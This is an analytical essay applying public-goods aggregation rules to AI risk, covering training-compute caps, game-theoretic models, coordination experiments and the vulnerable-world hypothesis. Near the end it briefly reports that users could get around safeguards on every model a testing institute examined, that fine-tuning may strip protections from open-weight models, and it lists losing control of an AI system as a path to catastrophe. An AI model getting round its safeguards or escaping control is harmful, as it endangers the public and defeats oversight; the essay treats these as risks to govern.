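# AI harms that need one actor and AI coordination benefits that need everyone

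## How separate actions combine into a shared outcome

Some outcomes affect a whole group but depend on what its members do separately. Clean air is one example, and the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be another. How much harm or good a single member can do depends on how the separate actions combine, which differs from case to case.

Once one laboratory or state releases a model that gives competent help with making a biological weapon, the capability is in circulation, even if every other developer has held such a model back. One actor can also weaken an agreement among governments and developers to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. If a major developer stays out, the system built to monitor the cap can't verify that developer's training runs, and those who accepted the cap on condition that their rivals did too have little reason to keep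 to it.

Together the cases suggest a gloomy argument that harms from AI will come more easily than the benefits of coordination technology (AI tools that help parties find, agree on, monitor or enforce joint arrangements), because one actor is enough to cause harm while the benefits need everyone to take part. Arrangements that need everyone are already under discussion. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the laboratories to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

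### Public goods

Economists call a good public if it is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* illustrates this with national defence, the standard example. Sally's enjoyment of it takes nothing away from Bob's, and she could not prevent his. Food is a private good because it is both rivalrous and excludable. Ocean fish are rivalrous, since a fish caught by one boat is lost to the others, but non-excludable, since nobody can easily close the sea. Satellite networks are non-rivalrous but excludable, which makes them club goods.

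People can benefit from a public good without contributing to it, so they are tempted to free-ride. This problem is worse between countries because a state can tax its citizens and regulate its companies, but no world government can do the same to states. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that arrangements among states have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to keep to them even without a higher authority to enforce them.

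*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the concept of a public good is useful for AI, and distinguishes the outcome from the means of achieving it. Freedom from catastrophic AI failures looks like a public good, because it protects people in every country whether or not they paid for it. Many of the means don't look like public goods, because computing power, research money and skilled people are all rivalrous and excludable. Blomquist and colleagues add that a state may keep a safety tool to itself for advantage, even where sharing it would make everyone safer.

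### The aggregation rules

The two properties determine who enjoys a good, but not how much of it a group gets from a given set of contributions. For a long time, economists assumed that the contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other possibilities matter in practice. The function that turns individual contributions into a shared outcome is the aggregation rule (Hirshleifer called it the "social composition function"). G is the shared level of the good, and g₁, g₂, …, gₙ are the contributions of n parties. The table shows an example with three parties who contribute 2, 5 and 9.

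| Rule | Formula | G for 2, 5, 9 | G if the 2 rises to 3 | G if the 9 rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest-link | G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best-shot | G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Under summation, an extra unit improves the outcome by the same amount no matter who contributes it. Cuts in carbon emissions work roughly this way. Under the weakest-link rule, only the lowest contributor can improve the outcome, and under the best-shot rule, only the highest contributor or someone who overtakes them can.

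Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods when the sea rises above the lowest dyke, however high the others are. For the best-shot rule, he had in mind a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community, which any one member's effort could win. Research often works this way. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of the greatest research effort achieving a breakthrough for everyone.

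Under a fourth rule, the threshold rule, the outcome appears once at least k of n parties contribute, as when a treaty enters into force after a fixed number of ratifications. Two special cases matter a good deal for AI. If k equals n, every party is necessary, as in a yes-or-no version of the weakest link, and if k equals 1, any single party is sufficient, as in a yes-or-no version of the best shot. Thresholds can also apply to amounts. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* describes a laboratory experiment in which groups could avert a bad event only by passing a threshold. In some groups, total contributions had to pass it. In others, every member had to reach a minimum, and nobody could make up for a member who fell short.

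Pure cases of the minimum rule are rarer than the textbook examples suggest. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that even the island example is not a pure case, because an islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland boundary. Protection without unanimity is therefore possible, but it costs more. Suppose two people share a square island equally, so that each half has a coastline as long as two sides of the square. Enclosing one half completely takes three sides of dyke, which raises that owner's cost by half but keeps their land dry whatever the neighbour does. If one owner does this and the other builds only along the coast, they build five sides of dyke between them, when four would have protected the whole island.

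When a benefit supposedly needs everyone, it is also worth checking whether one party can protect itself if others don't act, as it could by building an inland dyke. For some AI risks, it seems that a party can't do this, or can't do it fully. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a company with strong security, which gets only limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit.

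Some softer rules fall between the pure ones. Under a "weaker-link" rule, adding to the smallest contribution raises the benefit most, but adding to the others also helps. Under a "better-shot" rule, adding to the largest contribution raises the benefit most, and adding to the others still helps. Arce and Sandler illustrate both rules with tables of benefits for two players. In their first weaker-link example, one unit from one player and none from the other yields a benefit of 2, where the pure weakest-link rule would yield nothing. A second unit raises the benefit to 4 if the idle player supplies it, but only to 3 if the active player does. In the better-shot example, the first unit yields 4, and a second raises the benefit to 7 if the active player supplies it or to 6 if the idle player does.

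Arce and Sandler class the enforcement of treaties as weaker-link and their verification as better-shot. The second classification matters for the training cap because one country with good satellites and analysts can do most of the watching for everyone. But developers also have to submit to inspection, and the better-shot description fits this less well, because a developer who keeps inspectors out leaves a gap that a better satellite fills only in part. Monitoring thus includes two contributions, watching and being watched, that combine under different rules.

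### Restraint and adoption have the same form

The same formula applies to both opening cases. They appear as opposites in the gloomy argument because one actor is enough in the first and everyone is needed in the second.

Let rᵢ equal 1 if actor i refrains from the dangerous action and 0 if actor i takes it. A single-actor harm is one that occurs if any one capable actor takes the dangerous action. The group therefore stays safe only if every rᵢ equals 1, which gives

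safety = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

Now let aᵢ equal 1 if party i joins an arrangement and 0 if it does not. A unanimity benefit is one that appears only if every required party joins, which gives

benefit = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₘ).

Preventing a harm that needs only one actor and securing a benefit that needs everyone are both weakest-link goods. Preventing the harm requires every actor to refrain, because any one of them can cause it. If rᵢ is actor i's restraint on a scale from 0 to 1, the harm is the maximum of 1 − rᵢ, which equals 1 minus the minimum rᵢ. Calling the first case best-shot and the second weakest-link means counting harmful acts in the first and cooperative acts in the second.

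A careful developer therefore cannot raise the minimum by becoming more careful. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches this conclusion about OpenAI's safety policy, because other actors might still deploy dangerous capabilities even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems.

The cases differ in what happens by default. If ten parties all do nothing, every r equals 1, so safety is complete, and every a equals 0, so there is no benefit. A single act then destroys the safety, while the benefit stays at zero even if nine of the ten act. Restraint means not acting, whereas adoption requires a burdensome act from each party. Barrett's *Why cooperate?*, a book on global public goods, makes a similar distinction in its chapter divisions. Besides chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, it has one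 on mutual restraint, about what states ought not to do, and another on coordination, about what they ought to do.

Whether restraint is the default depends on the actor. A country without an AI industry doesn't have to do anything to avoid releasing dangerous models, but a leading developer's default is to train the next model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer who slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities, or to secure a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage while society at large gets the safety. Securing weights also requires action, not just restraint. The OpenAI proposal likewise combines the two, since a laboratory would stay below a limit by not building and would pass it only after putting safeguards in place. The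 difference in defaults is therefore real, but it is smaller for the developers whose restraint matters most.

The two minimums may also cover different parties, which is why the formulas above use n for one and m for the other. Safety from a single-actor harm depends on everyone who has the capability, and that group grows as the capability spreads. A unanimity benefit can depend on a smaller group, because it needs only the required parties, those without whom the arrangement yields nothing. For a cap on very large training runs, these might be a handful of companies and two or three governments.

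### Applying the rules to AI

De Neufville and Baum (2021) made an early attempt to apply this theory to AI in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*. They complained that writing on the subject was poorly grounded in the social science of collective action, which they define broadly as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. They mainly distinguish situations in which individual and collective interests converge, such as establishing common AI platforms, from those in which they diverge, such as a race to build a technology first. They combine this distinction with the properties of the goods involved. In his summary of the primer, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) also lists another important issue, whether a situation depends mainly on one actor's effort or requires many actors to contribute. This is the question of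 the aggregation rule, though the summary does not sort AI problems by rule.

Blomquist and colleagues classify the development of safety assessment standards as aggregate effort, and compare it with the regulation of ozone-depleting chemicals. They classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link, needed in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone. They compare these with disease surveillance. Technical breakthroughs, for example in robustness or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), are best-shot.

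The first assignment is the least secure. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If that happens, strict standards in nine countries do not make up for lax ones in the tenth. Writing a standard may well depend on summed effort, but applying it is closer to a weakest-link problem.

The best-shot classification has a similar limitation, because a breakthrough protects people only where developers use it. Blomquist and colleagues do say that solutions must reach everyone. One can model the whole process as a best-shot stage followed by a weakest-link stage. Let d be the quality of the best method anyone has found, and let uᵢ be the level up to which developer i applies methods. The protection against a single-actor harm is then the smaller of d and min(u₁, …, uₙ). Once d exceeds the lowest uᵢ, more research adds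 no protection until the developers at that lowest level apply better methods. Some evidence suggests that AI safety is already partly in this position. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

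Sorting cases by aggregation rule also leaves out incentives, which Blomquist and colleagues discuss separately. A rule maps contributions to an outcome but doesn't include what each party gains or loses. Suppose a monitoring system gives two developers a benefit of 2 each if both join, and joining costs each of them 1. Each then does best to join if the other does. If a developer who stays out while the other joins also makes a commercial gain of 3, staying out becomes the better choice whatever the other does. The payoffs have changed, but the benefit of monitoring still depends on the minimum of the two contributions.

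*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the corresponding gap for a single-actor harm. Two developers race, and a failed deployment by either one imposes a ruin cost D on both. Let π be the chance that deployment succeeds and I the cost of investing. When the winner takes everything, the leader finds deployment worthwhile once the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. A planner who cared about both developers would count the ruin cost twice and wait until the prize exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. With I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.8, the thresholds are 37.5 and 62.5. For any prize between them, the leader will deploy too early even if it fully accounts for its own risk of ruin.

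It is an open question which set of payoffs describes frontier AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor gains by breaking an agreement whatever the others do, from an assurance problem, in which nobody gains by breaking it alone. It argues informally that frontier development is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma, but does not claim to have established this in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may face a trade-off between advancing their own AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that slow them down, particularly if they believe that other countries are not adopting comparable measures. In either game, a government could hold back from adopting safety measures for that reason.

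## Incentives under each aggregation rule

Whether a party contributes depends on its payoffs and on the aggregation rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* isolates the effect of the rule by fixing the payoffs and changing only how efforts combine. It models two agents whose separate efforts keep a shared computer system running. The model would equally fit two developers who maintain a safeguard that protects them both.

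Agent i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit. The efforts combine into F, which is their sum, their minimum or their maximum, depending on the rule. The system works with probability P(F), and each extra unit of F helps less than the one before. If the system works, agent i receives a value vᵢ, so its expected payoff is

vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ.

In this example, reliability is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), which is 0 without effort and approaches 1 as effort grows. Both agents value a working system at 10, but each unit of effort costs one agent 1 and the other 2.

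An agent working alone would add effort until the benefit of the next unit equaled its cost, which happens where vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ. Since P′(F) = e^(−F), the agent's preferred level is ln(vᵢ/cᵢ), which depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost. That ratio is 10 for the low-cost agent, which prefers ln 10, or about 2.30 units, giving a reliability of 0.90. The ratio is 5 for the high-cost agent, which prefers ln 5, or about 1.61 units, giving a reliability of 0.80.

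### Summation

When efforts add up, the high-cost agent has no reason to contribute once the total reaches 1.61, but the low-cost agent wants to continue to 2.30. In the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither agent would change alone), the low-cost agent does all the work and earns 9 − 2.30 = 6.70, while the other contributes nothing and earns 9. Varian finds that, in general, the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines reliability and everyone else free-rides.

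The resulting reliability of 0.90 is too low because the low-cost agent ignores what the other agent gains. A planner who counted both agents' benefits would have the low-cost agent continue until 20e^(−F) = 1, which takes 3.00 units and gives a reliability of 0.95. Sometimes the high-cost agent does the work instead. If it valued the system at 30, its value-to-cost ratio would be 15, and it would supply everything at twice the necessary cost per unit.

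The order of moves can reduce reliability. If the low-cost agent goes first and the other can see its choice, the low-cost agent can contribute nothing and leave the high-cost agent to supply 1.61 units. The low-cost agent then earns 8 instead of 6.70, and reliability falls to 0.80. If the high-cost agent goes first, it contributes nothing and the low-cost agent supplies 2.30 units, as before. Varian therefore recommends that the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first when the goal is high reliability.

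### Weakest-link

Under the weakest-link rule, effort above the other agent's level does not raise reliability, and dropping below that level reduces it for both. Each agent therefore matches the other, up to its own preferred level. Every pair of equal efforts between 0 and 1.61 is an equilibrium, with reliability anywhere from 0 to 0.80. The upper limit is the preferred level of the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio.

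At the social optimum both agents supply the same effort x, and another unit from each costs 3 in total. The optimal effort satisfies 20e^(−x) = 3, which gives 1.90 units each and a reliability of 0.85. This effort lies between the two agents' preferred levels. In a 1985 correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer compares the range between those levels to a contract curve, along which one party can gain only at the other's expense. Moving from 1.61 units to 1.90 raises the low-cost agent's payoff by 0.21 and lowers the high-cost agent's by 0.08. If the low-cost agent paid the other 0.15 for the extra effort, both would be better off.

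It helps here if one actor moves first and the other can see the move. The first mover chooses 1.61, knowing the other will match it, which eliminates all the worse equilibria. The first mover only needs to predict that the other will follow its own interest, and doesn't have to trust it. Rivals who make gradual concessions use a similar idea.

### Best-shot

Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, with the agent who has the highest benefit-cost ratio contributing alone. That is an equilibrium in this example, but so is the high-cost agent contributing alone. Suppose the high-cost agent supplies its preferred 1.61 units. The low-cost agent then earns 8 by free-riding. If it contributed instead, its effort would count only once it exceeded the other agent's, so it would have to supply the full 2.30 units and would earn about 6.70. The high-cost agent has no reason to stop either,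 because it earns about 4.78 by contributing and would earn nothing if it stopped.

This could not happen under summation, because the low-cost agent could add 0.69 units to the other's 1.61 and earn 8.31 instead of 8.

Cornes and Hartley (2007) prove more generally, in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, that a best-shot game has one equilibrium for each player whose preferred level is high enough that everyone else would rather free-ride on it than contribute. In the example, the second equilibrium disappears if the high-cost agent's cost rises above about 3.30, because the low-cost agent then prefers to do the work itself.

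| Rule | Contributions in equilibrium | Reliability in equilibrium | Reliability at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | Low-cost agent alone, 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Weakest-link | Both equally, from 0 to 1.61 each | 0 to 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Best-shot | Low-cost agent alone, 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Best-shot | High-cost agent alone, 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Two laboratories that could each develop a safety technique for everyone might get stuck, each hoping that the other will pay for it, or the less suitable one might end up doing the work. Transfers can help. Cornes and Hartley describe two players with incomes of 8, one of whom expects to be the sole contributor. If that player gives 4 units of income to the other, the other becomes the only one willing to contribute. The expected contributor's payoff then rises from 16 to 24, and the other player's rises from 32 to 36.

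### Less free riding, more need for assurance

Hirshleifer's results are awkward for the pessimistic argument about AI. He found that a benefit that needs everyone tends to suffer less from free riding than one that depends on total contributions, even though every party has a chance to shirk. As Varian summarises the results, underprovision grows with the number of contributors under summation, while under weakest-link the equilibrium and efficient amounts both stay roughly constant.

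In an example with identical agents, each values the system at 10 and pays 1 per unit it contributes. Under summation, equilibrium reliability is 0.90 however many agents there are, but the optimum rises from 0.95 with two agents to 0.99 with ten. Under weakest-link, the best equilibrium and the optimum are both 0.90 for any number of agents. Agents have no incentive to free ride under this rule, because an agent that contributes nothing gets no benefit.

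If a monitoring system cannot work without a particular government, that government cannot stay out and free-ride on the others. It must have another reason to hesitate, and there are two possibilities in the model. It may doubt that the others will do their part, which makes the situation an assurance game, or it may have less to gain. If one government expects little benefit from a cap on training runs, or finds inspection especially costly, its preferred level of inspection limits everyone's. Varian shows that when costs differ, adding agents tends to make this problem worse by raising the highest cost in the group, which lowers reliability under the weakest-link rule. Adding agents also tends to reduce the lowest cost, which raises reliability under the summation rule.

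The two rules call for different remedies. Under summation, a fine on the low-cost agent equal to the other's loss from a failure gives it the right incentive. A court could even pay the fine to the other agent as compensation. Full compensation would remove that agent's reason to make any effort, but the planner didn't want its effort anyway. Under weakest-link, the same compensation would lead the compensated agent to stop contributing, and the minimum would fall to zero. Varian shows that a negligence rule works instead, under which an agent pays only if its effort fell short of a standard of due care. If the standard is 1.90 units, it is an equilibrium for both agents to meet it. Varian also points out that the standard acts as a focal point, which helps the agents settle on the best of the many equilibria. Governments have no common court to fine them, but an agreed safety standard could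 still help them in this way.

All this assumes that every agent wants the system to work. Restraint from a single-actor harm is also a weakest-link good, but one actor may be indifferent to the harm or want it. That actor's preferred level of restraint is zero, so the only equilibrium is at zero, and assurance will not change this. Varian briefly models such a conflict between a defender and an attacker, with reliability depending on the difference between their efforts. If effort is less burdensome for the defender, relative to what it stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If effort is relatively less burdensome for the attacker, the defender has to exert its maximum effort. The hopeful result about free riding therefore applies to AI coordination benefits, but it does little to reduce the danger from a determined attacker.

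### Softer rules, hidden costs and ways out

Even in coordination, free riding returns if effort above the lowest level still does some good, as in the weaker-link games of Arce and Sandler. In these games, each of two players contributes 0, 1 or 2 units, and each unit reduces the contributor's payoff by 2. In their example with strongly diminishing returns, the only equilibria in pure strategies have one player contribute 1 unit and the other nothing, which gives the contributor a payoff of 1 and the other player 3. Each would get 4 if both contributed 2 units, but either could then raise its own payoff to 4.5 by cutting back to 1 unit. A monitoring arrangement that works fairly well with one reluctant member may therefore suffer more free riding than one that fails completely without that member.

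Cornes and Hartley use weaker-link rules to question whether the parties would settle on the best weakest-link equilibrium. Under their conditions, a weaker-link game has only one equilibrium. As the rule approaches a pure minimum, that equilibrium approaches a level below the best weakest-link one, and this limit falls as players join. For example, if each player divides 12 units between private use and the public good, and utility is the product of private use and the shared level, each contributes 6 in the best weakest-link equilibrium. With n players, each player's contribution in the weaker-link equilibrium approaches 12/(n + 1), which is 4 for two players and 1 for eleven.

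Varian's model also assumes that agents know each other's costs, which rival governments and developers often don't. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) instead assumes that each party knows only its own cost. Its example is two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will go to the less guarded source. Each country has intelligence about the threat that the other lacks. In this model, even the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule is inefficient.

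When the lower contribution sets the shared level, a party contributes less if it can't be sure the other will match it. Suppose a shared level G is worth G − G²/2 to each of two parties, and each party's cost per unit lies between 0 and 1, with a probability of √c that it is below c. A party with a cost of 0.25 would contribute 0.75 if it could count on a match. In the best equilibrium it contributes only 0.5, because the other party may have a high cost and contribute too little for the extra effort to matter. The expected shared level is 1/3, compared with 1/2 if both costs were known. If all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, neither party contributes anything even in the best equilibrium, whereas the expected level would be 1/3 if costs were known.

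Talking first can fix this, but only if the parties can reveal enough. Barbieri and Malueg show that when parties can state their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium and they do as well as if they had known each other's costs. The group then adopts the level that its highest-cost member prefers. A party that exaggerates its cost risks pulling the level below what it wants, and one that understates it risks having to do too much. If security concerns limit the parties to a rough message about whether conditions are favourable, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Coordination technology could help if it let governments disclose precise costs without exposing the intelligence behind them.

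An outside option also changes the incentives by reducing how much an agent can lose because of other people's doubts. As Brooks pointed out, an islander can wall in a whole plot instead of relying on the neighbour's dyke. If the low-cost agent in Varian's model could protect itself completely for 1.5 per unit, the ratio of three sides of dyke to two, it would supply 1.90 units and earn about 5.65. The best joint equilibrium gives it 6.39, so it loses only 0.74 if coordination fails, whereas without the outside option it could lose everything.

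Self-protection brings back some free riding, because once one islander has built the inner wall, the neighbour can use it and needs to build only two sides. If the islander who wants less protection builds first, the other has to build a complete higher wall, and together they build six sides instead of five. Brooks finds similar ways to escape the weakest link in other textbook cases. Wartime convoys, which supposedly moved at the speed of the slowest ship, left a ship with engine trouble behind, and the Queen Mary crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort, relying on speed. For AI, the low equilibria of the weakest-link model are most worrying where no such escape exists.

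### Experiments with the three rules

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory under all three rules. The theory predicts the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. The results strongly confirmed these predictions when subjects moved in sequence, but subjects who moved simultaneously, with sealed bids, made only partial progress towards what the theory predicts. This fits Varian's result that a visible first move removes the uncertainty from a weakest-link game.

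*An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the best-known evidence on simultaneous moves, the 1990 experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil. Undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 got only $0.10. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round.

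If everyone chose an effort of 7, nobody could gain by switching, yet groups of 14 to 16 failed to reach that outcome. Efforts varied widely at first and then fell, and within ten rounds 72% of subjects were choosing the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round, which suggests that the subjects understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to 1 within five rounds, even though they had just coordinated successfully.

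Pairs did much better when the same two people stayed together. About 90% of subjects in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs for each round, effort showed no clear trend. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from several studies of similar games. The table shows the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round.

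| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 (best) | Lowest effort was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Small doubts about what others will choose explain much of this. A subject who expects everyone else to choose either 7 or 1, and is deciding between the same two numbers, should choose 7 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. If each of 14 others independently has a 95% chance of choosing 7, the chance that all of them do is only 49%.

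Weber suspected that many large firms and communities manage to coordinate, when large laboratory groups don't, because they started small. He tested this with groups of 12 students, using the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In five control sessions, all 12 played from the beginning, and the lowest effort fell to 1 every time. In nine other sessions, two students played alone for several rounds. The others then joined, nearly always one at a time, after seeing the lowest effort in every earlier round. Three of these groups kept their lowest effort at 7 up to 12 members. One more stayed at 5 and another at 3 or above until the last rounds, when both fell. Three had fallen to 1 by the time they reached full size, and one was at 4 when it reached full size but fell soon afterwards.

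The newcomers' knowledge of the group's history seems to have been essential. In three sessions where they joined without it, the minimum had fallen to 1 by the time the group had eight members. The samples are small, though, and the difference between the informed groups and the controls is significant only at the 10% level when each session counts as one observation. Growing at the right speed is also difficult. In a separate experiment, Weber let one participant in each group decide when to add members, and all four managers went too fast at first. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7.

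### From students to states

Researchers disagree about how pessimistic these experiments should make us. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reviews the experiments that followed and concludes that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Lower effort costs, fixed partners, longer games and smaller steps between choices all helped. Communication also helped, including simple messages in which subjects announced their intended choices. Weber is more cautious about its benefits and cites studies in which large groups found coordination difficult even when they could communicate.

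Experiments with student groups can show that a shared interest in the best outcome is not enough to produce it. They are good evidence because everyone had the same stakes and knew the payoffs, and nobody gained by defecting, which rules out the usual explanations for failure. The experiments also give some reason to expect that fewer parties, a known history and visible moves will help governments too, since these work by reducing doubt about what others will do.

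The failure rates from these experiments don't transfer to governments. Devetag and Ortmann note that researchers in this field have paid little attention to external validity and have not calibrated their games to real cases. Governments can negotiate for years, pay each other and write treaties, while the students in the original games had to guess in silence over small sums, so the experiments probably overstate how often coordination would fail. But the standard game also leaves out governments' unequal stakes, their secret information and the possibility that some gain by staying out.

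Group sizes in the laboratory are also hard to translate to AI agreements. Even if a training cap needs only two or three governments, laboratory results already differed greatly between groups of two and groups of three. A government also differs from a single student, and the relevant number rises if companies must comply too.

The experimenters announced the true minimum after every round, and large groups still fell to the lowest level. To get the equivalent information, a government considering a training cap would first have to build monitoring good enough to show what the least careful party was doing.

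## Harms that need only one actor

In the weakest-link games, every player wanted the shared level to be high. A single-actor harm needs only one party that doesn't want this, or that wants it and makes a mistake. The argument that AI creates such harms has four premises:

1. Some AI capability can cause a catastrophe.
2. At least one actor can obtain it.
3. At least one actor who has it will use it, on purpose, by mistake or by losing control of an AI system.
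4. Nobody else can block the effect.

All four have to hold for the same capability. Much of the recent evidence about what AI can do unaided comes from hacking, but the deadliest scenarios tend to involve biology.

Suppose that n actors have the capability, that each uses it with probability u, and that each use gets past everyone else's defences with probability b. If these chances are independent, the harm occurs with probability 1 − (1 − ub)ⁿ. When ub is 1%, the probability of harm is about 5% for five actors and 63% for a hundred. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many actors have the capability, even if each is very unlikely to cause harm.

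### The vulnerable-world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and a technology can't be uninvented once it is drawn.

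Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and some glass were enough. Governments could have tried to suppress the physics or confiscate the materials, but he expects the secret would have leaked anyway and many cities would have been destroyed.

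According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

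He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and one actor is not enough in all of them.

| Vulnerability | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example | Is one actor enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nuclear weapons | Only if a single incident is devastating |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive | Yes |
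| Type-2b | Very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage | Much worse global warming | No |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk that nobody foresees | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Yes |

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be a Type-1 vulnerability, but one person could hardly build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. The devastation would come from hundreds of people who each destroyed a city. Bostrom contrasts this with a biological weapon that is harder to make, taking five semi-skilled people a year, but that would let one group kill billions with a single release.

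In a sceptical reply, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups have become more destructive over time, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme scenarios leads to bad policy. The missing trend is some evidence against the hypothesis, but it can't rule out a sudden change, because the easy bomb would not show up in the data until someone invented it. His objection about policy is stronger, since Bostrom thinks that general protection would require far more surveillance and global governance. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

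Even if the urn contains black balls, an AI model may not be one. A model supplies knowledge and labour, but a biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory work. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Such expertise removes one obstacle to making a weapon but leaves others. The first premise is therefore plausible for biology, but nobody has demonstrated it.

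### Who can obtain the capability

The company that trains a dangerous model has the capability from the start, so in a narrow sense the second premise is true as soon as the first is. One could object that only a few large companies can train frontier models, and that these companies answer to governments, customers and courts. The argument is much weaker if the capability stays with them.

So far, however, capabilities have spread within months. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which users can download and run. They performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in spring 2026.

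Safeguards slow the spread, but not reliably. In 2025, AISI found that users could get around the safeguards of every model it tested. In October 2026, it found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training by a user might remove the protection.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone else has the same capability. This lead time helps much less when there is no known fix, as might be the case for a new pathogen.

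### Bad intentions

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Such people are rare, so the risk depends on how many people have access to such weapons. If one person in a million would use a weapon, a random group of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including at least one, and a random group of a million has a 63% chance.

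The people who can build advanced weapons have usually spent years in training, have careers to lose, and work with colleagues who might notice something wrong. This may explain some of the safety the world has enjoyed so far.

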